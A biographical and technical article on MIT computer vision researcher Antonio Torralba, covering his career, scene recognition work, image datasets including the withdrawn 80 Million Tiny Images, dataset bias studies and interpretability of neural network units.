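# Antonio Torralba: career and work, from Barcelona and Grenoble to MIT

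## How did Torralba get from Barcelona and Grenoble to a chair at MIT?

Antonio Torralba is a computer vision researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to MIT EECS's *Antonio Torralba, three MIT alumni, named ACM Fellows*, he is Delta Electronics Professor of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science and heads the faculty of artificial intelligence and decision-making (AI+D). In the same article, he describes his aim as building systems that can "perceive the world like humans do". He trained as a telecommunications engineer in Barcelona and received his doctorate in Grenoble in 2000.

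Computer vision is the study of how to make computers extract information from images, such as what objects a photograph contains or how fast something in a film is moving. Much of the field now relies on neural networks, which are programs that connect many simple computing elements and learn the strengths of the connections from examples. Torralba's research group is in CSAIL, MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. He works for EECS, the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, which is made up of three overlapping units called faculties, including AI+D.

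The fullest account of Torralba's early years is the speech he gave in March 2022, when the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC), where he had taken his first degree, gave him an honorary doctorate. The ceremony booklet, *Acte d'investidura del Dr. Antonio Torralba com a doctor honoris causa* (UPC, 2022), contains the speech and an oration by Ferran Marqués, a professor at the university. The two men give slightly different dates for Torralba's arrival in the United States, and MIT's biographies differ from both on other points.

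### Majorca and Barcelona

Torralba grew up on Majorca. When he was 13, his parents gave him a Commodore 64 home computer. He learnt to program on it and designed video games, though artificial intelligence already fascinated him more.

*Putting the ‘art’ in artificial intelligence*, a December 2011 MIT News profile, describes some of the programs he wrote in those years. One recognised handwritten numbers, and another picked out the verb and the noun in a sentence. He was proudest of a third, which showed how the night sky would look in a given direction or from another planet. Only the number recogniser was computer vision in the present sense. Vision involves working out what is in the world from a picture, and the sky program did the reverse, using a known arrangement of stars to produce the picture a viewer would see.

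Torralba taught remedial classes and spent the money he earned on books. He was interested in mathematics, physics, computer science and electronics, as well as philosophy, neuroscience and psychology, because he wanted to read anything that touched on the nature of intelligence. He read about researchers in other countries and hoped to become one.

At 18 he left for Barcelona. He wanted to study artificial intelligence, but no degree in it existed, so he enrolled in telecommunications engineering at UPC. He does not explain in his speech why he chose that over computer science or physics. The degree was still reasonable preparation, because telecommunications engineers learn to recover information from imperfect signals, and he later did his doctorate in signal, image and speech processing.

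Torralba's first research was in calorimetry, the measurement of the heat that a material absorbs or releases. With a grant for undergraduates, he joined Vicenç Torra's calorimetry laboratory in UPC's Department of Applied Physics. The laboratory was studying shape-memory materials, which return to an earlier shape when heated. Torralba helped build the apparatus for the experiments, doing work that ranged from soldering components to programming the temperature control systems.

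In the last year of his degree, he went to Grenoble for his final project through contacts of another professor, Joan Cabestany. There he could finally do research in computer vision, which he said in a 2022 speech was what he had really wanted to do. According to the MIT News profile, this interest began a little later, during his doctorate. The difference is small, since both accounts place his first serious work on vision in Grenoble, and the speech, given almost thirty years afterwards, may well overstate how firm his early preference was. He received his UPC degree in 1994 and stayed in France.

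### Grenoble and retina-like circuits

Torralba did his doctorate at the Institut National Polytechnique de Grenoble under Jeanny Hérault. He summarizes his subject as neuromorphic circuits and vision.

A neuromorphic circuit is an electronic circuit that processes signals in a way modelled on nervous tissue. A conventional vision system records an image, turns the brightness at each point into a number and sends all the numbers to a processor. A neuromorphic vision chip does part of the calculation beside each light sensor, at all the sensors at once, and often uses continuously varying voltages and currents instead of digits. *Bio-inspired Visual Motion Estimation* (Orchard and Etienne-Cummings, 2015) traces the field to Carver Mead, who had argued 25 years earlier for copying biological processing in silicon. Estimating visual motion was an obvious application. The paper points out that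 it takes a great deal of computation, yet sighted animals depend on it and do it robustly and efficiently.

The retina is the simplest example of the approach. Suppose that resistors connect each light sensor on a chip to its neighbours. The voltage at each point then leaks into the points around it, so the resistors do the averaging without any programming, and the grid holds a blurred copy of the image. If the circuit subtracts this copy from the original, areas of even brightness cancel out and the edges remain.

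Velocity is harder, since the circuit must relate changes across space to changes over time. In 1986 John Tanner and Mead presented a compact motion detector with an analogue circuit at every pixel, which applied what engineers call a gradient method. Write I(x, t) for the brightness at position x and time t. If a pattern slides along at velocity v without otherwise changing, then

v = −(∂I/∂t) / (∂I/∂x).

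If a patch of an image gets brighter by 2 units with each pixel to the right, and the brightness at one fixed pixel falls by 6 units per second, the patch is moving right at 3 pixels per second. These early chips had low accuracy. The formula divides by ∂I/∂x, which is close to zero where the image is nearly uniform, so a trace of electrical noise there produces a very large false velocity.

Torralba entered this line of work as a doctoral student. Torralba and Hérault (1997) presented *From retinal circuits to motion processing*, which its subtitle describes as a neuromorphic approach to velocity estimation, at a European symposium on artificial neural networks. *Minimal complexity velocity-tuned filters with analogue neuromorphic networks* followed in *Neural Processing Letters* in 1998 (bibliography page *Antonio Torralba*).

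A velocity-tuned filter responds most strongly to patterns that move at one particular velocity. To see what that demands, picture stripes drifting past a single light sensor. If the stripes repeat every 10 pixels and move at 30 pixels per second, the sensor sees 3 cycles of light and dark each second. Finer stripes that repeat every 5 pixels produce 6 cycles per second at the same speed. In general the flicker rate f equals the velocity v times the number of stripes per pixel, k:

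f = v · k.

A filter tuned to 30 pixels per second therefore has to pass every combination of f and k that satisfies f = 30k, for both coarse and fine stripes, and suppress the others. With several such filters tuned to different speeds, a system can estimate velocity by comparing how strongly each one responds, without dividing by a brightness gradient at a single point. But each filter needs its own components and connections at every pixel, and a chip has little room for them. This is why the 1998 title refers to "minimal complexity" and its subtitle to a theoretical approach to efficient design.

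These two papers are easy to miss because the computer science bibliography dblp splits authors called Antonio Torralba into three people. The MIT professor is *Antonio Torralba 0001*, number 0002 works in electronic engineering at the University of Seville, and number 0003 belongs to the Grenoble institute. The Grenoble author and the MIT professor are the same person. The Grenoble author's institution, period and subject match the professor's own account, and he wrote with the man the professor names as his supervisor. The main entry therefore lacks the papers on retina-like circuits.

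During his thesis years, Torralba worked on circuits and also began working with Aude Oliva on how to describe a scene as a whole. Their collaboration led in 2001 to the gist descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises a scene's layout without identifying its objects. That work, far more than the circuits, became the basis of his research in the United States.

### The postdoctoral years

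Torralba said in 2022 that he decided to try his luck in the United States after his thesis. Accounts differ on how long he then spent as a postdoctoral researcher.

MIT CSAIL's undated biography, *Antonio Torralba*, gives MIT's standard account, in which he did postdoctoral training at the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences and CSAIL from 2000 to 2005. Jane Halpern, who writes for the EECS department, repeats those dates in *Professor Antonio Torralba elected 2021 AAAI Fellow* (2021). Torralba himself told the audience at the UPC ceremony that he got a postdoctoral position in 2001 in the group of William T. Freeman, a computer vision researcher at MIT. Marqués, speaking at the same ceremony, said Torralba was at MIT from 2000 to 2007, first as a postdoctoral associate and then as a research scientist.

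Most of these details are consistent. A postdoctoral associate holds a temporary training post, whereas a research scientist is a member of the research staff, so the end dates of 2005 and 2007 may refer to different posts. The only way to reconcile the two accounts is if Torralba moved from the first post to the second in 2005, though neither MIT nor Marqués dates the move.

The starting date is less certain. The MIT biographies list two units, so he could have arrived in Brain and Cognitive Sciences in 2000 and joined Freeman the following year. That department would also have suited him, since he had just spent part of his doctorate on a model of how people take in scenes. But Torralba described going straight from finishing the thesis to Freeman's group and mentioned no earlier post at MIT. He may have left out a short first appointment, or the biographies may count from the year of his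 doctorate. The sources do support that he reached MIT in 2000 or 2001 and was in Freeman's group from 2001.

Either way, he spent six or seven years there before he got a faculty post. Torralba credited two lines of work from that period with helping him get it: his studies of how an object's surroundings help a computer recognise it, and his collections of labelled images, among them LabelMe, an online tool for annotating pictures that he and Bryan Russell created in 2006.

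### Professor at MIT

MIT hired Torralba as an assistant professor in 2007. Marqués said Torralba became an associate professor in 2008 and a full professor in 2014. MIT's own notices neither confirm nor rule out the 2008 date, and they contradict the 2014 date.

An associate professor at MIT may or may not have tenure (a permanent appointment), and the university lists the two kinds of promotion separately. MIT News' *Corporation announces faculty promotions and appointments* covers promotions that took effect in July 2009, and Torralba is in neither group. He is also missing from the list MIT News published for July 2010. His absence is somewhat informative because the lists include colleagues from his department who later became full professors on the same day he did. Jing Kong became an associate professor without tenure in 2009, and Luca Daniel received tenure in 2010.

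In its December 2011 profile, however, MIT News called Torralba a tenured associate professor. The simplest explanation is that he became an associate professor without tenure in 2008, as Marqués said, and received tenure between the July 2010 round and the profile. Since MIT's promotions normally take effect on 1 July, he most likely received it in July 2011. This is an inference, because the lists would look the same if he had received tenure with the new title in 2008, although that would have been remarkably quick for someone who had joined the faculty only the year before.

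His promotion to full professor is better documented. MIT News' *Faculty promotions announced in EECS* reports that the department announced it in February 2015, effective 1 July. This is more reliable than a date in a speech seven years later, because MIT published the notice at the time and gave the day the new rank began. The earlier date may come from the academic year of the decision, which began in 2014.

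In explaining the promotion, the department credited Torralba with showing the importance of context in object recognition, introducing scene recognition as an area of computer vision with Oliva, and creating several widely used datasets. Since receiving tenure, he had extended his work on scene understanding and begun working on computational photography, which uses computation to produce or improve photographs, and on bias in image databases. He had also created new courses in his field and contributed to the department's large introductory class. Bill Freeman, whose group Torralba had joined as a postdoctoral researcher about 14 years earlier, was one of the three associate department heads who announced the promotion.

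Torralba has since held two endowed chairs, which are professorships funded by a donation, usually named after the donor, and held in addition to the rank of professor. The first was the Thomas and Gerd Perkins Professorship, which he still held on 12 January 2021, when Halpern reported his election as a fellow of an artificial intelligence society. By 4 February 2026 he held the Delta Electronics Professorship, according to Halpern (2026), *Antonio Torralba, three MIT alumni named 2025 ACM fellows*. MIT's biographies and announcements do not date the change, which happened sometime in the five years between those two notices. At the UPC ceremony, held during that period, Marqués mentioned his rank of full professor but neither chair.

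## What did he do with Oliva, Freeman and Efros on scenes and image collections?

In the 1990s, a typical object detector cut an image into thousands of patches and ran a classifier on each one. Face detectors worked this way, and their success led other researchers to build hundreds of similar systems for cars and pedestrians. In his UPC speech, Torralba called such models reductionist because they could find one kind of object but didn't describe the scene around it. Much of his work with Aude Oliva and William Freeman used the rest of the image. He later worked with Alexei Efros to examine the image collections that the whole field, including Torralba himself, used to train and test its systems.

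### The gist descriptor

Oliva and Torralba (2001), in *Modeling the Shape of the Scene*, started from experiments on human vision. People take in the meaning of a scene in less than 200 milliseconds. They can recognise a familiar kind of place from blurred blobs in which no object is identifiable, and they often fail to notice when an object moves or disappears. This suggested that a program, too, could name the scene without first finding the objects in it. (Torralba's address on the paper is MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences, which supports MIT's account that he held a post there.)

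To find out which properties matter, Oliva and Torralba asked 17 people to sort 81 photographs by overall structure, ignoring objects and types of place. Most separated natural scenes from man-made ones and open scenes from enclosed ones. The researchers settled on five properties: naturalness, openness, roughness (loosely, how small and detailed the main elements are), expansion (how strongly parallel lines converge into the distance) and ruggedness (how far the ground departs from the horizontal).

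They then had to estimate these properties from pixels. In overlapping windows centred on an 8 × 8 grid, they measured how much of the image's variation lay at each orientation and each scale, from coarse to fine. They compressed the results into fewer than 50 numbers, w₁, w₂ and so on, and computed each property as a weighted sum:

s = d₁w₁ + d₂w₂ + d₃w₃ + …

To find the weights d for openness, for example, they arranged 500 photographs by hand from most open to most enclosed and fitted the weights that best reproduced the order. For natural scenes, horizontal edges near the middle of the picture, where a horizon would be, count towards openness, and texture near the top counts against it.

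The gist descriptor, in the version for which Oliva and Torralba released code, leaves out the named properties and keeps the local measurements. The program applies 32 filters to the image, one for each pairing of 4 scales with 8 orientations. Each filter responds most strongly to edges or stripes of a particular size and direction. The program divides each of the 32 response maps into a 4 × 4 grid and averages the strength of the response in each cell:

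4 scales × 8 orientations × 16 cells = 512 numbers.

A greyscale picture of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 values, so the descriptor is 128 times shorter. A beach gives high values for horizontal edges in the middle rows of the grid, while a street between tall buildings gives high values for vertical edges at the sides. Averaging within cells discards exact positions, so a car can be in a slightly different place in the picture without changing the descriptor much. To compare two pictures, the program subtracts one descriptor from the other, squares the differences and adds them up.

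In the 2001 paper, a program used the estimated properties to classify scenes. It gave each new picture the most common label among the labelled pictures with the closest values. It had to tell coasts, countryside, forests and mountains apart in about 1,500 natural scenes, and highways, streets, close-up views and tall buildings in about 1,400 urban ones. It was right 89% of the time on average, where guessing would give 25%. Without any information about layout it still reached 86%, so most of its accuracy came from the mixture of orientations and scales across the whole image.

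Those figures make the method look a little better than it was, because natural and urban scenes were tested separately and the pictures were typical examples on which at least three of four observers had agreed. On their web page for the paper, Oliva and Torralba also give results for a harder test with all eight categories together, in which a classifier trained on 100 pictures per category averaged 83.7%. It mistook 13% of open-country pictures for coast and 12% of coast pictures for open country, understandably, since both are often wide views with a horizon.

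Gist remained one of the most common image descriptors for about a decade. But Oliva and Torralba had chosen its filters and grid by hand, and after 2012 neural networks that learn their filters from examples replaced such descriptors. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, describe how researchers found that what a network learns from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, also helps with other visual tasks. It then became normal to train a network once on a large collection and reuse it. Torralba took the same approach to scenes with Places, a collection of millions of images.

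### Context and shared features

In Freeman's group, Torralba used the same whole-image approach to find objects. Earlier models of context had mostly relied on hand-written rules, and the subject had fallen out of favour. From 2003 he published models that learned from examples instead, with Freeman, Kevin Murphy and others. Context can help narrow down what an object is. In an example from MIT News, an object on a table is unlikely to be very large, which rules out many possibilities.

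The calculation combines two kinds of evidence, the appearance of a patch and the type of scene:

odds of a car given patch and scene = odds of a car given the scene × (probability of the patch if there is a car ÷ probability of the patch if there is not).

Suppose a blurred patch is 50 times more likely to appear where there is a car than where there isn't. On a street, the odds of a car at that spot might be 1 to 10 without the patch, and the patch raises them to 5 to 1. In a kitchen, the starting odds might be 1 to 10,000, and the same patch raises them only to 1 to 200. A detector that uses only the patch must give the same result in both places. Gist was useful here because it let a system identify the scene without first recognising the objects, so the scene could then help it recognise them.

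In 2003 Torralba also used pictures to illustrate how objects relate to their backgrounds. He took many photographs from Cambridge, shifted and scaled each one so that a person was at the centre, and averaged them. Averages of this kind can show structure well beyond the outline of the object. If people appeared equally often against every kind of background, the area around the figure would blur into a uniform grey.

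People rely on context too, at least when the image is poor. In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman showed people colour pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. Viewers could name and outline many of the objects, but they couldn't identify the smallest of those objects when each was cut out and shown alone.

With Murphy and Freeman, Torralba also trained detectors for many classes of object together, letting them share features, the visual patterns that a detector looks for. The usual practice was to train a separate detector for each class, which becomes difficult when there are hundreds of classes and few labelled pictures of each.

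Sharing features between classes reduces the number of examples needed. If ten classes of vehicle have 20 labelled pictures each, ten separate detectors must each learn what a wheel looks like from 20 pictures, whereas a shared wheel feature can be learned from all 200. When an eleventh vehicle is added, the system can already detect wheels and needs examples only to learn how they fit with the other parts. Sharing also saves computation, since the system can search an image for wheels once and use the result for every class. Sharing helps little with a class that resembles none of the others.

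### LabelMe and 80 Million Tiny Images

This learning required labelled images, and the existing collections were too small. Researchers who wanted to label their own had to write the software first. Torralba and Bryan Russell's LabelMe let anyone mark and name the objects in a picture, and researchers could ask other people online to help. Torralba regards it as one of the forerunners of crowdsourced image labelling. LabelMe suited crowded scenes. The collection of eight scene types that he and Oliva distribute in its format has more than 29,000 labelled objects in 2,600 pictures, about 11 per picture. Older collections such as Caltech-101 tended to show a single object in the middle of the picture.

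Torralba built 80 Million Tiny Images with Freeman and Rob Fergus, and they described it in a journal article in 2008. The collection had a vast number of pictures and almost no human labelling. The three wanted to know whether quantity could replace clever algorithms. A large enough collection should contain something close to any new picture, and a program can then copy the labels of the nearest matches.

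Such a collection would fit on the hardware of the time only if the images were very small, so they first tested how small an image could be before people struggled to recognise the scene. Six participants sorted pictures into 15 types of scene at several resolutions. At 32 × 32 pixels in colour, their accuracy was only 7% lower than at full resolution, but it fell quickly at smaller sizes.

Torralba and colleagues then took 75,062 non-abstract nouns from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. Their program entered the nouns into seven image search engines and downloaded up to 3,000 pictures per word. After eight months it had 97,245,098 images. Removing blank pictures and duplicates within each word left 79,302,017, which took up 760 gigabytes and fitted on one hard disk. They called the pictures "loosely labeled", since each label was just the search term, and judged the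 collection too large for the available methods of cleaning it up.

Torralba and his co-authors had checked whether the pictures matched the words, at least for a sample of 78 animals, but they had not checked the words themselves. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, found that the collection had inherited ethnic slurs from WordNet as category names for photographs. They pointed out that no one had audited it before, although the widely used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 collections derive from it. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with one racial slur, and other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester". Prabhu and Birhane also objected that none of the people pictured had consented. Torralba and his co-authors had noted that 23% of the images contained people.

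The Register prompted the response by contacting the dataset's creators before publishing *MIT apologizes, permanently pulls offline huge dataset*. Torralba told its reporter that the laboratory had not known about the offensive material. He apologised and said, "It is clear that we should have manually screened them." He gave the number of nouns as 53,464, well below the figure in the article. He may have been thinking of an online visual dictionary made from the collection, which covered about 50,000 words.

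Torralba also said at that point that the collection was offline while the offending material was removed. In their published statement, he, Freeman and Fergus withdrew it for good, apologised to anyone it had affected, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. They blamed the fact that the images had been gathered automatically using WordNet, and explained that 80 million images were too many to inspect and could be hard for people to recognise at 32 × 32 pixels.

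Of the two reasons, the number of images is the stronger. At one second per picture, inspection would take about 22,000 hours, or 11 years of full-time work. The small size of the images is a weaker reason, because the 2008 experiments had shown how much people can recognise in such pictures. Still, participants in those experiments missed about 10% of cars, and inspectors with a similar error rate would miss a great deal of offensive material. Someone could have read the list of 75,062 nouns in a few days and removed the slurs. That would have been a sensible precaution in 2008, but it would not have caught offensive pictures filed under harmless words, or dealt with consent.

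### Dataset bias

Torralba had criticised his own collections on different grounds nine years before the withdrawal. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) asked whether the field's image collections represented the visual world or had each become a small world of its own. Efros was then at Carnegie Mellon University. Four of the 12 collections they examined came wholly or partly from Torralba's work: LabelMe, Tiny Images, SUN09 and 15 Scenes.

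Their best-known experiment was a game called Name That Dataset. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 pictures from each of the 12 collections, then had it identify which collection a new picture came from. If the collections were all fair samples of the same world, it could do no better than guessing, which would be right about 8% of the time. The best version was right 39% of the time, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training pictures.

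Some of this is unsurprising, because one collection may contain city streets and another single objects. So Torralba and Efros repeated the test with only cropped cars from five collections. The classifier scored 61%, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly had side views and ImageNet had many racing cars, while small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe. People could play too, and at the 2011 conference where the two presented the paper, the computer vision researcher Lana Lazebnik matched every collection correctly and won a dinner.

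A recognisable style may be harmless, so the second experiment matters more. Torralba and Efros trained systems to recognise cars and people on one of six collections and tested them on all six. They measured average precision, which is close to 100 when a system ranks nearly all the pictures with a car above those without one. On the task of deciding whether a picture contained a car, the average score was 53.4 when training and test pictures came from the same collection and 27.5 when they did not. The largest drop, from 96.9 to 26.7, was for the system trained on Caltech-101. Training on LabelMe also led to a drop, from 26.6 to 11.5 for recognising people.

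They also expressed the loss as an exchange rate. On the test pictures of PASCAL, a popular benchmark, one LabelMe car was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL car as a training example, so it took about four LabelMe cars to replace one PASCAL car.

Part of the trouble was in the pictures without the object. Nearly every photograph of a boat also shows water, so a system can score well by detecting water unless its training set includes plenty of rivers and lakes with no boats. This is awkward for Torralba's earlier work, which taught detectors to use just this kind of context. Water helps a detector find boats as long as the two go together as they did in training, but otherwise it misleads the detector.

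Torralba and Efros could not say how far any collection departed from reality, because they could only measure that against another sample of reality, which may have biases of its own. They also did not blame the data alone. People grow up in limited surroundings and still learn to see well elsewhere, so better algorithms might cope with biased examples. Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, including Torralba and Efros, tried this approach in a 2012 follow-up, *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*. Their model learns one set of weights common to all the collections and a separate correction for each. As with the shared wheels, the common weights can draw on examples from every collection.

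More than a decade later, the game had become easier for computers. Liu and He, then at Meta, chose three huge collections gathered from the web for general training (YFCC, CC and DataComp). A network trained on a million pictures from each identified the source of new pictures 84.7% of the time, where guessing gives 33.3%. Twenty researchers with machine learning experience averaged 45.4%, even with unlimited time to browse labelled examples. As a control, Liu and He split a single collection at random into three, and the network did no better than guessing on new pictures. It had therefore found real differences between the original collections rather than just memorising the training pictures. Their networks also still did best on the collection they had trained on.

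*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) set out to identify those differences. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that most of the 84.7% has little to do with what the pictures show. The collections contain photographs of different original sizes, and shrinking them all to one size leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. Networks could tell the collections apart even with computer-generated images that had no meaningful content. Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped real pictures by content, using a network trained to ignore changes of scale and cropping, and found that the groups matched the collections hardly better than chance.

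Their objection considerably weakens the headline number. Liu and He had tried to rule out such traces by blurring the pictures and adding noise, but neither step necessarily removes the effects of resizing. However, the grouping test probably understates the differences between collections. Automatic grouping follows the largest differences between pictures, such as animals against buildings, and would miss a smaller one, such as one collection having more weddings than another. The human players beat chance, and some mentioned visible cues such as DataComp's white backgrounds. The objection also applies less to the 2011 result on recognising cars, because that result measured how much worse the systems performed on other collections, and the cars in those collections were visibly different.

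## What did he, Bolei Zhou and David Bau find inside neural networks?

Oliva and Torralba knew what each number in the gist descriptor measured, but even a neural network's designers can't tell in advance what each filter it learns will respond to. Torralba has worked on this problem since 2014, first with Bolei Zhou and then also with David Bau, who were both at CSAIL when they began. The work grew out of a new image collection.

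### Places

Networks trained on ImageNet had become very good at recognising objects by 2014, but scene recognition lagged behind. Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2014) suspected the training pictures were the reason. ImageNet's photographs mostly show one main object, and what a network learns from them may not help much in telling a kitchen from a restaurant. In *Learning Deep Features for Scene Recognition Using Places Database* they introduced Places, then a collection of more than 7 million labelled pictures organised by type of scene.

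The finished collection has 10,624,928 pictures in 434 categories, according to Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Places*. To get varied results, they searched the web for each scene name with 696 common adjectives, such as "messy" and "sunny". They found about 60 million pictures and paid online workers to check them. Each batch included 60 pictures whose category the researchers already knew, and they kept the batch only if the worker got at least 90% of those right. A second round of checking removed a quarter of the pictures that had passed the first. People therefore checked every picture in Places, but not every picture in 80 Million Tiny Images.

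Zhou and colleagues also tested Places for the narrowness that Torralba and Efros had criticised in earlier collections. They showed people pairs of pictures from Places, ImageNet and an older scene collection called SUN, and asked which pair looked most alike. People picked the SUN pair 50% of the time, the ImageNet pair 33% and the Places pair 17%, so Places was the most varied of the three. Torralba was the fourth of five authors on both papers, with Zhou first and Oliva last.

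### Object detectors and class activation maps

The labels in Places name only the scene, so a photograph labelled "bedroom" has no labels for the bed or the lamp. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, examined what a convolutional network had learned from 2.4 million such pictures. The network named the right scene out of 205 half the time, compared with 40.8% for a simple classifier that used features from an ImageNet network. Each layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across the output of the previous layer. A unit consists of one filter and the map of its responses across the image.

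The researchers first removed pieces from pictures one at a time, always choosing the piece that mattered least to the correct answer, until the network got the scene wrong. For bedrooms, the last version the network still recognised contained the bed in 87% of cases, but a window in only 21%. This suggested that the network was using objects to recognise scenes.

They then measured how large an area of a picture a single unit depended on by covering small patches in about 5,000 positions and recording how the unit's response changed. In the last convolutional layer, the area was about 72 pixels across, far less than the 195 the design allowed. Online workers saw the 60 pictures that produced the strongest responses in each unit, with the relevant area highlighted, and named what the pictures had in common. Of the layer's 256 units, 15 responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, each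 to a different kind.

Objects that were more useful for recognizing scenes tended to have more units that detected them. The number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was in scenes, and at 0.84 with the number of scene types for which it was the best single clue. But units and objects did not correspond one-to-one. Several units detected lamps, and 115 of the 256 units detected no object. Zhou and colleagues accepted that the network might also be using textures or parts of objects.

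Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, traced a classification back to the part of the picture behind it. They simplified the end of the network so that it added up each unit's responses over the whole picture, multiplied each total by a weight for the class, and added the results to get the class's score. The order of the additions makes no difference, so the same weights can be applied at every point (x, y) to make a class activation map:

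M(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + …

Here f₁(x, y) is the first unit's response at that point and w₁ is its weight for the class. Suppose that for "ski resort" a snow unit has weight 2 and a bed unit has weight −3. On a slope where the snow unit responds at 4 and the bed unit at 0, the map's value is 8. On a white pillow, where the responses are 1 and 3, it is −7.

The map can also locate objects. In ImageNet's competition, where a system gets five guesses at the name and position of an object, the method failed on 37.1% of pictures, though it was trained without marked positions. The paper compares this with 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network trained with marked positions. That comparison is flattering, because GoogLeNet, the network that Zhou and colleagues had adapted, failed on only 26.7% when trained with marked positions, and their own figure was 42.9% before they added a hand-tuned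 rule for drawing the boxes. Still, the method was an easy way to see where the evidence for a classification lay, and it lowered classification accuracy by only one or two percentage points in most of the networks they tried. Torralba was last author, traditionally the senior researcher's place, on this paper and the one on object detectors.

### Network Dissection

A class activation map shows which parts of an image a network relies on, but not what the units there respond to. Asking online workers about each unit was slow, so *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the comparison between units and concepts. Bau and Zhou shared first authorship, and Torralba was again the last author.

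They assembled a collection called Broden, in which people had labelled pictures with more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. A program runs every picture through the network and records each unit's responses. For each unit it finds the level that only the strongest 0.5% of responses exceed, enlarges the response maps to the size of the pictures, and keeps the areas above that level. It then compares these areas with the areas that people labelled with each concept:

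score = pixels in both areas ÷ pixels in at least one of them.

Suppose a unit's strongest responses cover 100,000 pixels across the collection, people labelled 80,000 pixels as "lamp", and 30,000 pixels are in both areas. Together the areas cover 100,000 + 80,000 − 30,000 = 150,000 pixels, so the score is 30,000 ÷ 150,000 = 0.20. Any score above 0.04 counts as a match, and the unit is named after the concept with the highest score.

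That threshold is low enough that, in this example, an overlap of 7,000 pixels would make the unit a lamp detector even if 93% of its area fell on other things. It can also be too strict for large concepts. If walls filled a fifth of all pixels, a unit that responded only to walls could score no more than 0.5% ÷ 20% = 0.025. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so their comparisons of networks are more reliable than their counts of detectors. They also had human raters judge the names given to units that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the program's names and 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The program did worse there because Broden had too few words for simple patterns.

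The rotation experiment tested whether single units were worth naming, since earlier researchers had reported that a random mixture of units was as easy to interpret as a single unit. At each position in the picture, the network's last convolutional layer gives 256 responses, which can be treated as coordinates in a 256-dimensional space. Bau and his co-authors rotated this space at random, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. For instance, if two units respond at 3 and 4, a 45-degree rotation gives (4 + 3)/√2 ≈ 4.9 and (4 − 3)/√2 ≈ 0.7. The rotation loses no information, and the next layer can undo it, so the network's classifications stay exactly the same.

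The rotated version matched 80% fewer concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. If single units were no different from other mixtures of units, it should have matched about as many. So training had lined up many concepts with single units, although the network could have been just as accurate without that. The experiment compared units only with random mixtures, and well-chosen mixtures might be easier to interpret than either.

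Network Dissection also did not show that each unit had only one meaning. One unit in GoogLeNet responded to both horses and dogs, and another to both white ellipsoids and jets. The method reports only the best match for each unit, so its list of names can omit such combinations.

### Switching units off and on

A unit that responds to snow may have no effect on what the network does. Ari Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that removing units that responded mainly to one class did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing others. Zhou, Bau and Torralba took up the question that year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. Chen, Ding and colleagues also concluded in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2019) that interpretable units were not critical to how well a network performs on new images.

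Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, measured how switching off units, by setting their output to zero, affected a network's recognition of each type of scene. The network sorted pictures into 365 types. The four units that mattered most to ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Without the top 20 units it fell to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 types fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the researchers kept those 20 and switched off the other 492 units in the layer, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%.

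Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such damage. Each type of scene makes up only 1/365 of the test, so failing on every ski resort would lower the total by less than 0.3 points. The two sides also meant different things by "interpretable". For Morcos and for Chen, an interpretable unit responded mainly to one class, such as ski resorts. In Network Dissection, it matched a concept, such as snow, which can help with many classes. Bau and colleagues found that the units important to the most classes matched concepts better than those important to one class or none, which is compatible with the critics' result. The ski resort test also confirms that recognising one type of scene took about 20 units, so the knowledge was still spread across many units.

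Networks that generate pictures allowed a more direct test. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, turns random numbers into a picture and is trained to make pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. A GAN's units help produce the picture, so switching one off changes what appears in it. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of a group of units by how much more of an object appeared when the units were forced on than when they were forced off. Freeman was a coauthor, and Torralba was the last author on both this paper and the 2020 one.

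In a GAN that drew churches, switching off the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels. Walls and windows then appeared behind the trees, none of which had been visible before. Switching on 20 door units added doors that suited the style and angle of the building. Switching on the same units in the sky or on a tree had almost no effect, so later layers must have suppressed the door.

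The method could also repair pictures. In about ten minutes, a person could find 20 units that caused visible faults. Switching them off lowered a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Bau and colleagues had picked test pictures in which the faulty units were very active, so the average picture would have improved less.

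Switching off twenty units erased most people and curtains from conference rooms but only shrank tables and chairs. In the 2020 study, a unit that matched windows was often inactive in pictures that had large windows, presumably because other units could draw them too. The authors wrote that objects tend to depend on more than one unit.

### Describing units in words

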